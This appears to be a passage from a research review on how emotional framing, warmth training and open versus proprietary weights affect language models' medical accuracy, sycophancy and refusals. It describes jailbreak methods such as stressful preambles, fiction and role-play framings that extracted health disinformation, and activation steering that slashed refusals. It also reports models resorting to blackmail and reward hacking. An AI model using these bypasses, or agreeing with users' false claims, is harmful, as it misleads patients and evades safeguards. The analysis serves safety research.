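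An Oxford Internet Institute page with the same title (2026) gives a medical example. Most models identify the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack as a hoax, but a warmer model may call coughing an "interesting response" to a heart attack.

### Sadness and false beliefs widened the gap

The researchers also added short personal statements to the questions. Some expressed sadness, anger or happiness, while others described the user's relationship with the model or how important the answer was. Separately, they tested questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how far the warm models' error rate exceeded the originals' in several of these conditions.

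| What the user added | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any of the three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A wrong answer | 11 |
| A wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The comparison for the last row gives a slightly different gap, 6.8 points, for questions with nothing added.)

Sadness widened the gap by about 4.5 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is some of the most direct evidence that distress can affect accuracy, because the question stayed the same. Emotion in general had a much smaller effect than a wrong answer, and adding it to a wrong answer widened the gap by only about one more point.

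These figures show that a warm style added more errors when the user was sad. They do not measure how much sadness harms an ordinary model, because they compare warm models with their originals. They also average over all four tests, only one of which was entirely medical.

Several checks suggest that warmth, and not just further training, caused the drop in accuracy. In one, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, brief and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions tested.

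The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but the rise in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. A general loss of ability seems unlikely, because the models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The rewriting is a possible weakness. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten messages against the originals, but this check could miss subtle changes such as a softened warning. If those were common, the models would have learned to be vague as well as warm. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold styles may differ in other ways too.

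System prompts telling the model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. When the user also suggested a wrong answer, these prompts lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. This matters for the emergency care simulation because the model playing the doctor was told to show empathy.

### Warmth does not explain most jailbreaks

The warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench about as often as the original models did. Warmth may therefore explain why a chatbot agrees with a sad user's mistaken belief about a medicine, but it does not explain why a chatbot writes forbidden content.

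The separation is not perfect. The conspiracy theory test counted refusals as correct, and the warm models still did worse on it. AdvBench is also a fairly insensitive test, because models tend to refuse nearly all of its plain requests. It could have missed a slight weakening of refusals, or one that appeared only when the user was distressed.

Warmth may not be an independent cause either. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that kindness and honesty often conflict in human conversations, so a model learns that they rarely occur together. They also suggest that raters reward warmth over correctness. The first explanation involves imitation and the second involves preference training, but in either case, training for warmth would strengthen a tendency the model already had.

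OpenAI's experience suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the company's decision to reverse a change to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy. However, they are uncertain how large the effect would be in commercial products, whose developers use more elaborate training.

### Competing objectives and gaps in safety training

These explanations build on an older, general account of jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called the conflict between safety and a model's other training goals "competing objectives", and the gaps in what safety training covers "mismatched generalization".

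To test the idea, they designed attacks around each weakness. These attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn mostly from developers' own safety tests. In two of the attacks, changing the element meant to create the conflict removed the effect, which is good evidence that the element mattered. The attacks they used to illustrate the two weaknesses relied on techniques such as formatting rules and encoded text, not on emotion.

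The account remains influential but unproven. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the same two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood.

Imitation and preference training both conflict with the training to refuse, which fits the idea of competing objectives. A plea makes a helpful reply more likely as a continuation of human text, and preference training has rewarded replies that satisfy the user. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not resolve this conflict, because it comes from the goals of training. The persuasion study is consistent with their argument, since capable models with reasoning still complied, though apparently less than an older model did.

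The warmth results fit this explanation less well. They involve a conflict between pleasing the user and being accurate, and refusal plays little part. A model can give a false answer about a heart attack without breaking any rule that its safety training covered.

Gaps in training may also explain more of the drug results than the word "sycophancy" suggests. Developers' examples of what to refuse probably included few requests for letters about identical drugs. The success of only 300 extra examples would be expected if the models had the relevant knowledge but had never learned to apply it to such requests, and equally if the examples corrected an excessive habit of agreement.

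Emotional wording could also exploit a gap in refusal training. Human writing contains plenty of fear and pleading, but refusal training may consist largely of harmful requests in plain language. Developers could test this by adding emotional versions of those requests. If the gap is the problem, the model should then refuse requests with similar wording, but it might still comply with unfamiliar kinds of appeal. If competing objectives are the problem, a strong enough appeal should sometimes work even after training on similar ones.

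Another test would be to put unrelated emotional text before the request. A story about a hurricane gives a model no reason to help and no user to comfort, so if harmful answers increased after it, neither competing objectives nor a habit of agreement would easily explain the increase.

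## Emotional background and the model's internal state

In the experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues, unrelated stressful stories made language models slightly more likely to answer harmful requests. The researchers attribute the rise to an emotional state that the stories induce in the model. The rise is probably real for these stories, but the evidence that an emotional state caused it is weak.

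### What the hypothesis claims

A language model computes each part of its answer from all the text it has received, so anything that comes before a request, emotional or not, can affect the answer. The more specific hypothesis is that emotional text changes this computation in a way that makes the model less likely to refuse the next request, even if the request is the same.

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that a stressful story may worsen the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described. The story might increase the conflict between helpfulness and safety, or put the model in a situation unlike the neutral ones in its safety training. They also suggest that threatening text may shift the model's attention towards immediate action and away from checking whether a request is appropriate. The experiment tested none of these explanations.

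### Thirteen texts before the same requests

The researchers used 13 texts. Five were stressful first-person stories about a combat ambush, a desert patrol, a hurricane, a home invasion and a highway collision. Six were relaxing, including ones about an autumn walk and a tropical beach. The other two were the neutral passages about legislatures and vacuum cleaners.

Each trial had three steps:

1. The researchers put one text in the system prompt.
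2. They sent one of the 520 AdvBench requests as the user's message, with its wording unchanged.
3. An automatic classifier judged whether the answer was harmful. It received the request and the answer but not the story, so the story could not influence its verdict directly.

They ran every combination of text and request on ten models, and also sent every request without any system prompt.

| Text before the request | Number of texts | Responses | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
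|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 2 | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 6 | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 5 | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Stressful stories raised the rate of harmful answers by 1.03 percentage points compared with neutral text, a relative increase of 65% (odds ratio 1.67). The 26,000 stressful trials produced 679 harmful answers, compared with about 410 expected at the neutral rate.

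The relaxing texts strengthen the case that stress matters. They were as irrelevant to the requests as the stressful stories, yet the rate was almost the same as with neutral text, so off-topic material alone cannot explain the rise after stressful stories. Any benefit from calm text would have been hard to detect, because the neutral rate was only 1.58%.

The rise was statistically significant in five of the ten models, including both open-weight and proprietary ones. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B tripled, from 1.25% to 3.77%. The rate for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose by almost as many percentage points (2.25) but started from 6.44%, so the odds ratio was only 1.38. Microsoft's Phi-4 hardly ever gave a harmful answer under either condition.

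GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no significant rise in harmful answers, and Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that safety training may help these models resist emotional manipulation. The data are too sparse to support this. Claude's odds ratio for a harmful answer under stress was 2.21, above the average for all ten models. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 9.96, so the data are consistent with stress either halving the odds or multiplying them almost tenfold.

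### Only five stressful stories

The 26,000 responses to stressful prompts came from five stories, each combined with the same requests on the same models. The significance test for the main result treated every response as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. A request that a model almost answers anyway may succeed after several of the stories, and one unusually effective story would affect 5,200 responses.

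A rougher but safer check treats each text as a single observation. Kuznetsov and colleagues report the attack success rate after each text for the five open-weight models. In the short versions, which exist for all 13 texts, the rates ranged from 3.23% to 4.19% after the five stressful stories and from 1.96% to 2.73% after the other eight texts. The two ranges do not overlap. If the labels were unrelated to the success rates, the chance that the five stressful stories would have the five highest rates would be 1 in 1,287.

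One odd story therefore did not produce the whole result. But this check depends heavily on the relaxing texts. With only the two neutral passages for comparison, the stressful stories would all rank highest by chance in one of 21 orderings, which makes the result fairly weak evidence.

Besides causing distress, the five stories also all put people in physical danger, and some involve violence, which might make a harmful request look less out of place. None is about grief or loneliness, and none is exciting in a happy way. Retelling the ambush story calmly would help separate violence from emotion, and a story about winning a race would show whether excitement has the same effect as fear.

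### How a model gets an anxiety score

Kuznetsov and colleagues measured the supposed emotional state with five psychological questionnaires designed for people. Two measure anxiety, one depression and one stress. The fifth measures a sense of coherence, a form of resilience, so a high score on it means less distress.

The researchers did not ask the models to fill in the forms, because chatbots' answers to such questions are sensitive to wording. They calculated the scores from the probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers:

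1. They turned each questionnaire item into a short question and paired it with a possible answer, such as "often".
2. They multiplied the probabilities of the answer's tokens to find how likely the model was to produce it.
3. They did the same for the other possible answers and for several wordings of the item. Answers that indicated frequent distress had positive weights, and answers that indicated rare distress had negative ones.
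4. They added up the items and standardised the total, so that 0 was the average across all models and texts and 1 was one standard deviation above it.

In an invented example, an item about nervousness has only two answers, "often" with a weight of +1 and "rarely" with a weight of −1. After an ambush story, the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is 0.2. After instructions for a vacuum cleaner, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, so the score is −0.2. The procedure requires access to token probabilities, so the researchers could apply it only to the five open-weight models.

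A higher score may largely reflect the story the model was given rather than a change in its emotional state, since any good predictor of text should expect more nervousness after a story about an ambush. Kuznetsov and colleagues use "stress" and "anxiety" as shorthand for how closely a model's output matches those concepts, and they do not claim that the models experience anything.

### The correlation disappears among stressful stories

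Nine of the texts also had a long version, which made 22 versions. Across these, scores on all five questionnaires correlated strongly with attack success, with absolute coefficients of at least 0.70. Depression had the strongest correlation, at 0.755. Kuznetsov and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability works through a consistent mechanism.

The correlations are much less informative than they look. The stressful stories scored high on both distress and attack success, while the other texts scored low on both. Anything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as the amount of danger in the text, will therefore also correlate with attack success.

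If distress scores really predict harmful answers, they should also predict them among the stressful stories alone. The table gives correlations for this test, calculated from the figures Kuznetsov and colleagues report for each version.

| Questionnaire | Correlation predicted by the hypothesis | Correlation among the ten stressful versions |
|---|---|---|
| General anxiety (GAD-7) | Positive | −0.30 |
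| Anxiety at the moment (STAI-S) | Positive | −0.78 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | Positive | −0.12 |
| Stress overload (SOSS) | Positive | −0.08 |
| Sense of coherence (SOC-13) | Negative | −0.06 |

The figures don't support the idea that a more "anxious" model is easier to jailbreak. The correlations for all four distress scales have the opposite sign from what that idea predicts, and the correlation for coherence is close to zero. The −0.78 should not be read as evidence that anxiety protects a model, because the scores behind it varied very little and the ten versions come from only five stories.

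The long version of the desert patrol story had the highest score on three of the four distress scales but the lowest attack success rate of the ten, at 2.85%. Kuznetsov and colleagues noticed that this story did not fit the pattern, and suggested that the ambush story was more effective because it combined high depression with high anxiety. But in their data, the patrol story scored slightly higher than the ambush story on both general anxiety and depression.

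A regression on 59,800 individual responses does not solve this. A rise of one standard deviation in the depression score multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 1.20, and the other scales gave similar results. But the responses come from running 520 requests on five models under 23 conditions (the 22 versions and no text), so they add no new stories. The regression also replaced the stress label with the questionnaire score. Including both would have shown whether the score predicts anything that the label does not.

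In another regression on the same responses, the long versions were no more effective than the short ones (odds ratio 0.98), so story length probably does not explain the effect.

### Earlier experiments with anxious text

The narratives came from *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), in which Ben-Zion and colleagues adapted clinical training materials to raise models' anxiety scores. Three of its authors had also worked on *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), in which Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write about 100 words on something that made them anxious, or on a neutral fact.

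Coda-Forno and colleagues gave an anxiety questionnaire to 12 models and kept the six whose answers stayed fairly consistent when the order of the options or the wording changed. All six scored higher for anxiety after anxious text than after neutral text.

The researchers then tested whether anxious text made the models more prejudiced. In one question, a grandfather and a grandson were trying to book a cab, and the model had to identify which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The description did not contain the answer, so picking either person showed bias.

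Most of the increase in bias in this study came from adding any text at all, although Kuznetsov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that anxiety amplifies bias. In a regression that also included the anxiety score, anxious text multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 compared with no text, and neutral text multiplied them by about 2.0, a difference that was not significant. The anxiety score had a small separate effect, with an odds ratio of about 1.08 for each one-unit rise.

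This differs from the later experiment, where neutral text made no clear difference to harmful answers. Without the neutral facts for comparison, Coda-Forno and colleagues could easily have attributed the whole increase in bias to anxiety.

### Emotional statements made two of the same models refuse more

More recent evidence suggests that emotion can make models more cautious. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both models gave significantly more harmful answers after stressful stories in the experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues. Miao and colleagues took 512 requests, some harmful and some harmless, and wrote a second version of each that began with a first-person emotional statement. They used half the requests to develop their method and the other half to test it.

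| Model | Harmless requests refused, plain then emotional | Harmful requests answered, plain then emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.19%, then 21.35% | 0%, then 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.25%, then 22.91% | 1.56%, then 0.52% |

Both models refused more harmless requests when the user expressed emotion. Some responses offered reassurance without addressing the question. The size of the increase is uncertain for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers sorted its responses to 128 harmless emotional requests by type, only 18 (14%) gave no substantive answer, well below the reported refusal rate of 22.91%.

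The results for harmful requests do not refute the earlier experiment, because a test this small could easily miss an effect of the same size. The test half contained 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. If Qwen3-8B had responded exactly as it did to the stressful stories, the expected number of harmful answers would have risen only from 1.6 to 4.8.

Kuznetsov and colleagues put their emotional stories in the system prompt, where developers normally put instructions, while Miao and colleagues put the emotion in the user's message, as part of the request. A frightened patient's message looks much more like those in the Miao study, so that study is the better guide to how these models treat an ordinary distressed user.

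### How researchers find emotions inside a model

Questionnaire scores depend on a model's output, but researchers can also examine its internal computations. Stanford's Luo Lab explains in an introduction to this research that a model processing text produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute its output. If fearful texts consistently shift these numbers in one way, that shift is a "direction" for fear. Researchers can then steer the model by adding this direction to its activations, and observe how its answers change.

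Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for two more basic dimensions that psychologists use to describe emotions. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or excited a person is. Fear and excitement both have high arousal but opposite valence. The researchers found the dimensions in four steps:

1. They collected the models' activations for a set of 211,225 short texts with labels for 27 emotions or for no emotion.
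2. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation for neutral texts from the average for texts expressing that emotion. This gave 27 directions.
3. They asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal.
4. They found the combinations of the main patterns in the 27 directions that best predicted those ratings.

The emotions formed a rough circle along these two dimensions, similar to the one psychologists find in people's ratings. To check the result, Sun and colleagues compared the models' activations for 44,728 English words with human ratings of the same words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which turned out to be the more important dimension for refusals.

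### What steering changes

Raising arousal made the models refuse much less. At the strongest setting, the refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87% to 5%. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a set of mostly harmless requests. Random directions made no systematic difference. Sycophancy rose when Sun and colleagues increased arousal and fell when they reduced it. The effects appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and in two sizes of Qwen3.

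This may explain the effect of the stressful stories, all of which have high arousal. But steering is far more powerful than anything a user can type. Sun and colleagues changed the activations at every layer and for every token. Strong steering along this direction cut refusals by 82 points, whereas the stories raised attack success by about one point. A lower refusal rate also does not guarantee a useful harmful answer, because a confused reply is not a refusal.

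If arousal is involved, it may act simply by changing which words the model is likely to produce. Refusals tend to contain words such as "sorry" and "can't", while compliant answers often begin with words like "sure". Sun and colleagues found that these two groups of words lie in different regions of the valence and arousal dimensions. Raising arousal may therefore make "sure" more probable and "sorry" less probable, and an answer that begins with "sure" is likely to continue helpfully. They call this lexical mediation. It could happen without danger distracting the model or the model giving safety less weight.

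Miao and colleagues' results are harder to fit into this account, because emotional statements made the same kinds of model refuse more. The two studies would agree if many of the statements expressed low-arousal emotions, such as sadness, but the published averages do not show whether they did.

Miao and colleagues also identified a group of features inside the models associated with refusal. Emotional statements shifted harmless requests towards this group, but harmful requests showed no consistent shift. The researchers then subtracted the average shift from the activations to see whether the extra refusals would go away. Refusals fell by 2.60 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.94 points in Qwen3-8B, but subtracting a random direction of the same size also lowered them by 1.82 points in each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the two reductions is about one request in 128.

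The main experiments used a much stronger version of this intervention and also measured its effect on accuracy. Scores on a general knowledge test rose from 58.4% to 60.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 65.0% to 61.5% for Qwen3-8B. These changes are side effects of steering a model away from refusal and do not show whether a frightened user gets less accurate answers.

### Anthropic's study of emotion concepts

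The best-known study of this kind examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model. Anthropic announced it in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which suggests why a language model might have something like emotions. Training pushes the model to act like a character with human characteristics, so it may be natural for the model to develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

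Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotion concepts that generalised across contexts and affected the model's output. Steering with these directions changed how often the model resorted to blackmail and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Both are serious failures, but they differ from giving false medical information.

Part of the evidence is open to a simpler interpretation. To show that the directions represent the concept of an emotion and not just the word for it, the researchers used stories whose writer was told not to use the word or its synonyms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether this precaution was enough by replacing the language model with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers based on which words tend to occur near each other. Averaging the vectors of the words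 in a story was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics and without the emotion word.

In Anthropic's example story for "desperate", a man faces arrest, he has lost his job, and his wife has left him. The story never uses the word, but it contains many words that often appear near it, so a method can detect desperation without understanding the man's situation.

This criticism does not apply to the steering results, because static word vectors have no behaviour to steer. It also does not apply to some tests in which one quantity, such as the severity of a danger, changed while the wording stayed nearly the same. The steering results are therefore the main evidence that these directions affect Claude's behaviour.

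### Functional states and feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for the internal patterns they found, which respond to certain situations and influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Steering experiments cannot settle whether it does, since the behaviour could change in the same way with or without feeling.

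This distinction is easy to miss when a model describes its own suffering. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), models given a series of therapy-style questions portrayed their safety training as trauma and evaluators as punitive authorities. Gemini's accounts were coherent and recurred across questions, and a warmer conversation made them more personal. According to the study, users may believe they have gained the trust of a vulnerable speaker when the model is only producing text that fits the conversation.

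Ordinary pushback can also trigger distressed output. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that models' replies became more distressed the more often they were told their answers were wrong. When neutral messages such as "go on" replaced the rejections, frustration did not increase, even on impossible puzzles. The persistent patients in the emergency care simulation also kept rejecting the model's answers and may have caused a similar reaction, but nobody has reported whether this made the models more willing to order a scan.

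### Medical answers

Kuznetsov and colleagues do not report a separate rate for health requests, so their experiment does not show whether stressful background text increases medical misinformation. It also does not show whether such text makes a model more likely to accept a false claim, because the models received only requests.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gives some idea of how a patient's fears affect newer models' medical answers, although the fear was part of the patient's question. The study simulated patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that have not burst. Some patients feared a rupture, while others feared the treatment. These fears point towards different medical decisions, and the comparison had no calm patient, so emotion was not the only difference between the prompts.

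The patient's fear affected the style of each model's answers differently. When patients feared a rupture rather than treatment, GPT-5.4 used fewer hedging words and cited guidelines more often (56% of answers against 38%). Claude Opus 4.6 also cited guidelines more often (66% against 48%), but it opened with empathy less often (28% against 48%). Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy more often (85% against 40%) and put its recommendation at the very start less often (4.5% against 30%).

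## Why open-weight and proprietary models differ

In most comparisons, open-weight models produce more harmful or false content than proprietary ones. Making a model downloadable does not in itself change its answers, so the cause is more likely other differences that tend to exist between the two groups, such as size, age, safety training or the filters around a commercial product. Few comparisons involve emotional framing, and the most direct one provides no clear evidence that such framing weakens refusals more in open-weight models.

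### Stressful stories raised the rate in both groups

Kuznetsov and colleagues added the same texts to the start of harmful requests and sent them to five open-weight and five proprietary models. The table gives each group's attack success rate. The relative rises and odds ratios are calculated from these rates.

| Models | Neutral text | Stressful stories | Difference (points) | Relative rise | Odds ratio |
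|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 2.44% | 3.80% | +1.36 | 56% | 1.58 |
| Proprietary | 0.71% | 1.42% | +0.71 | 100% | 2.01 |

Stressful stories added about 14 harmful answers per 1,000 requests in the open-weight models and about 7 in the proprietary ones, where the rate doubled from a much lower level. The open-weight models are therefore the bigger practical concern. The odds ratio better measures how much the stories weakened refusals, because it depends less on the starting rate. It was somewhat higher for the proprietary models, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

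The two groups also overlapped a great deal. Two proprietary models, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, had odds ratios of 2.66 and 2.17, well above the 1.38 for the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B. A t-test that treats each model as one observation and compares the groups' average rise in percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.27. With only five models in each group, a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

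Llama-3.1-8B also strongly affects the open-weight average. It produced about 67 of that group's 127 harmful answers after neutral text. Without it, the group's rate of harmful answers would be 1.44% after neutral text and 2.58% under stress, a difference of 1.13 points.

Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, showed no effect of stress. It gave harmful answers to about 2 of 1,040 requests after neutral text and 4 of 2,600 after stressful stories. This is good evidence that an open-weight model can refuse nearly everything on a standard list of harmful requests. The evidence that Phi-4 is immune to stress is weak, because with so few harmful answers the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.15 to 4.37.

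Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture and safety training seem to matter more than whether its weights are available. Their results fit that view, but the experiment did not vary architecture or safety training separately.

### Six consumer platforms, without emotional framing

Other studies show how much models differ without emotional prompts. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six platforms between November 27 and 30, 2025. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that alkaline diets cure cancer. A third of the requests asked directly, a third asked the model to play a character, and a third presented the task as fiction.

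The table shows compliance rates. The last column is calculated from the other results.

| Platform and model | Direct | Character | Fiction | All 90 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% | 67% |
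| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% | 73% |

Meta AI, the only platform here that runs an open-weight model (Llama 4), had the highest overall rate. Copilot's rate was only 7 points lower, and the proprietary models differed from one another by up to 67 points. Knowing that a model is proprietary therefore does little to help predict how its platform will respond to such a request.

The wording of the request changed the models' safety ranking. Gemini was as safe as Claude on direct requests, but it complied every time when the same kind of request involved a character. Modi and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards respond much more to phrasing than to substance. Grok, in contrast, complied less often with character requests than with direct ones in one comparison.

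Zero failures in 90 attempts is a strong result, but the true compliance rate could still be as high as about 4%. The audit also counted answers with a clear disclaimer as safe, which the Zurich experiment by Vinay and colleagues did not, so the two studies' compliance rates are not directly comparable.

The audit repeated requests from a 2023 study, so it also gives some idea of change over time. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot produced disinformation in response to direct requests in 2023 but did not do so in 2025. Copilot became less safe with a newer model. It refused every direct request when it ran GPT-4 but complied with almost half of them when it ran GPT-5.

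### DeepSeek refused more at first

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes them as comparable in size to leading proprietary ones. They can therefore help test whether open-weight models do badly only because they are small. Yang, Tian and colleagues compared two DeepSeek models with five GPT products in February and March 2025, again without emotional framing.

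The researchers sent each product up to four requests for a false medical statement with two supporting references. The first was direct. If the model refused, they said the text was for fiction, then asked it to write as a doctor who believed the claim, then repeated that request in a new conversation. The figures for the other GPT products are calculated from the study's totals.

| Model | Complied with the direct request | Complied by the fourth round |
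|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 98% |
| GPT-4o reasoning (Copilot) | 38% | 70% |
| Other four GPT products, average | 40.5% | 83% |

Both DeepSeek models refused direct requests more often than the GPT products did, but they stopped refusing almost entirely once the researchers mentioned fiction. DeepSeek-V3 complied with all 36 of the requests it had first refused, and DeepSeek-R1 with 37 of 38. Their weakness was a failure to keep refusing after a simple change of wording, rather than a general readiness to write disinformation. A study that tested only direct requests would have found the open-weight models safer.

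The numbers are less precise than they look because the 50 tests of each model covered only 14 false statements, one for each medical specialty. Some of these were debatable, such as the claim that coffee is bad for the heart. The prompt also asked for a scientifically accurate statement, which is an odd request about a false claim. With different statements, the order of the models in the first round might change, but the DeepSeek models would probably still comply almost every time by the end.

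Medical ability did not explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-4o reasoning model each gave a fully correct diagnosis in 30 of 47 real cases, but their final compliance rates differed by 28 percentage points.

These results matter because hospitals can run open-weight models on their own computers, which keeps patient data on site. Yang and colleagues cite a count of more than 820 Chinese hospitals using DeepSeek by May 2025. But they tested DeepSeek through its website, so their results do not show how a hospital's installation would respond.

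### Differences in accepting false claims

In the benchmark by Omar and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%, according to Science-Based Medicine. But gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest practical susceptibility of all 20 models, so the results don't show a clear advantage for proprietary models.

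The University of Nebraska Medical Center instead names GPT-4o as the least susceptible model, probably because Omar and colleagues also used a combined score for rejecting false claims and recognizing fallacies. GPT-4o could have led on that score while gpt-oss-20B accepted the fewest false claims.

Models trained further on medical text did surprisingly badly. Digital Health Insights' *AI is susceptible to authoritative-sounding false health claims, just like humans* (2026) reports that they accepted between 30% and 55% of the false claims. MediPhi, which refused almost everything, must be an exception. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's account describes the medical models as consistently worse than general ones, but that can't hold for every pair, because Gemma-3-4B, a general model, accepted more than 55%.

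It is also unclear whether medical training made the medical models more likely to accept false claims. A small medical model may accept more of them than GPT-4o simply because it is small. To find out, researchers would have to compare each medical model with the general model it started from.

### When the more accurate models were easier to sway

An earlier study by Lim, Kang and colleagues, *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), made that comparison and reached the opposite conclusion about proprietary models. The researchers tested five proprietary and three open-weight models on medical exam questions. The prompt contained a false hint that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer. The researchers varied whether the hint sounded certain or tentative, whether those physicians were experienced, and whether the model was supposed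 to be a medical expert or an assistant.

The proprietary models were more accurate without the hint but lost more accuracy with it. GPT-4o was the most susceptible. In two families, the stronger model was also easier to mislead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet more susceptible than Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The accuracy of the Llama-3 models hardly changed and occasionally improved.

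An assertive tone had the largest effect overall. Proprietary models responded more strongly than open-weight models to a false hint that was both confident and attributed to experts, but the supposed experience of the other physicians made more difference to the open-weight models. The claim that proprietary models are more vulnerable to authority is therefore only partly right. None of these prompts expressed distress or pleaded with the model.

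Lim and colleagues suggest that proprietary models have learned to agree with users because they have had more training on human preferences. This fits the view that sycophancy comes from human ratings, but there are at least two less interesting explanations.

First, a more accurate model can lose more percentage points without being easier to mislead. Suppose a false hint turns one third of any model's correct answers into wrong ones. A model that starts at 90% accuracy falls 30 points to 60%, while one that starts at 45% falls 15 points to 30%. Odds ratios also make the first model look easier to mislead (0.17 versus 0.52). The fairest measure here is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.

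Second, the prompt told the model to choose its answer "accordingly". A model that follows instructions well should follow this hint, while a weaker one may ignore it. Naming the correct option, even to dismiss it, might also lead a confused model to choose it. This would explain why some open-weight models improved. Lim and colleagues attribute the gains to confusion and inconsistent reasoning rather than better medical understanding. In some cases, the models gave the right answer with a wrong explanation.

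All three open-weight models had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study therefore compared small models with leading commercial models of the time, and cannot show whether a large open-weight model would also resist the hint.

Its comparison of medical training is better controlled because Llama-3 8B and Med42, a medical version of it, are the same size. Med42 was more accurate and less affected by the supposed expertise of the source, though an assertive tone still misled it. This is some evidence against the view that medical training generally makes a model easier to mislead.

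### Newer results from 2026

The strongest evidence for a general gap comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which covers 72 models. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The middle half of the proprietary models all had rates below the open-weight median, so a few unusually safe models do not explain the gap. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model with a violation rate of 93.3%, about as high as the worst open-weight models. The study concerns robot control, so these percentages are not rates of medical misinformation.

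*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would act on false notices requesting passwords, payments or schedule changes. Most of the notices had nothing to do with medicine. Each model had simulated tools that let it, for example, make the payment. In one version of the test, the model first had to rate how credible the notice was.

| Model | Harmful action, no rating | Harmful action, after rating |
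|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% |

Gemini-3.6-Flash, the only proprietary model, did much better than the others, but it was also by far the newest. The result could mean that proprietary models are safer, that newer models are safer, or that Google has improved its training since it made the two Gemma models.

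The tests with simulated patients have a similar problem. Proprietary models did better in those by Manoranjan and colleagues and by Joy and Farhan, but the open-weight models that did badly, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-3-4B, were small or old. Mistral Medium 3.1 is proprietary, yet it gave in during every consultation in the emergency care simulation.

### Safety training and size

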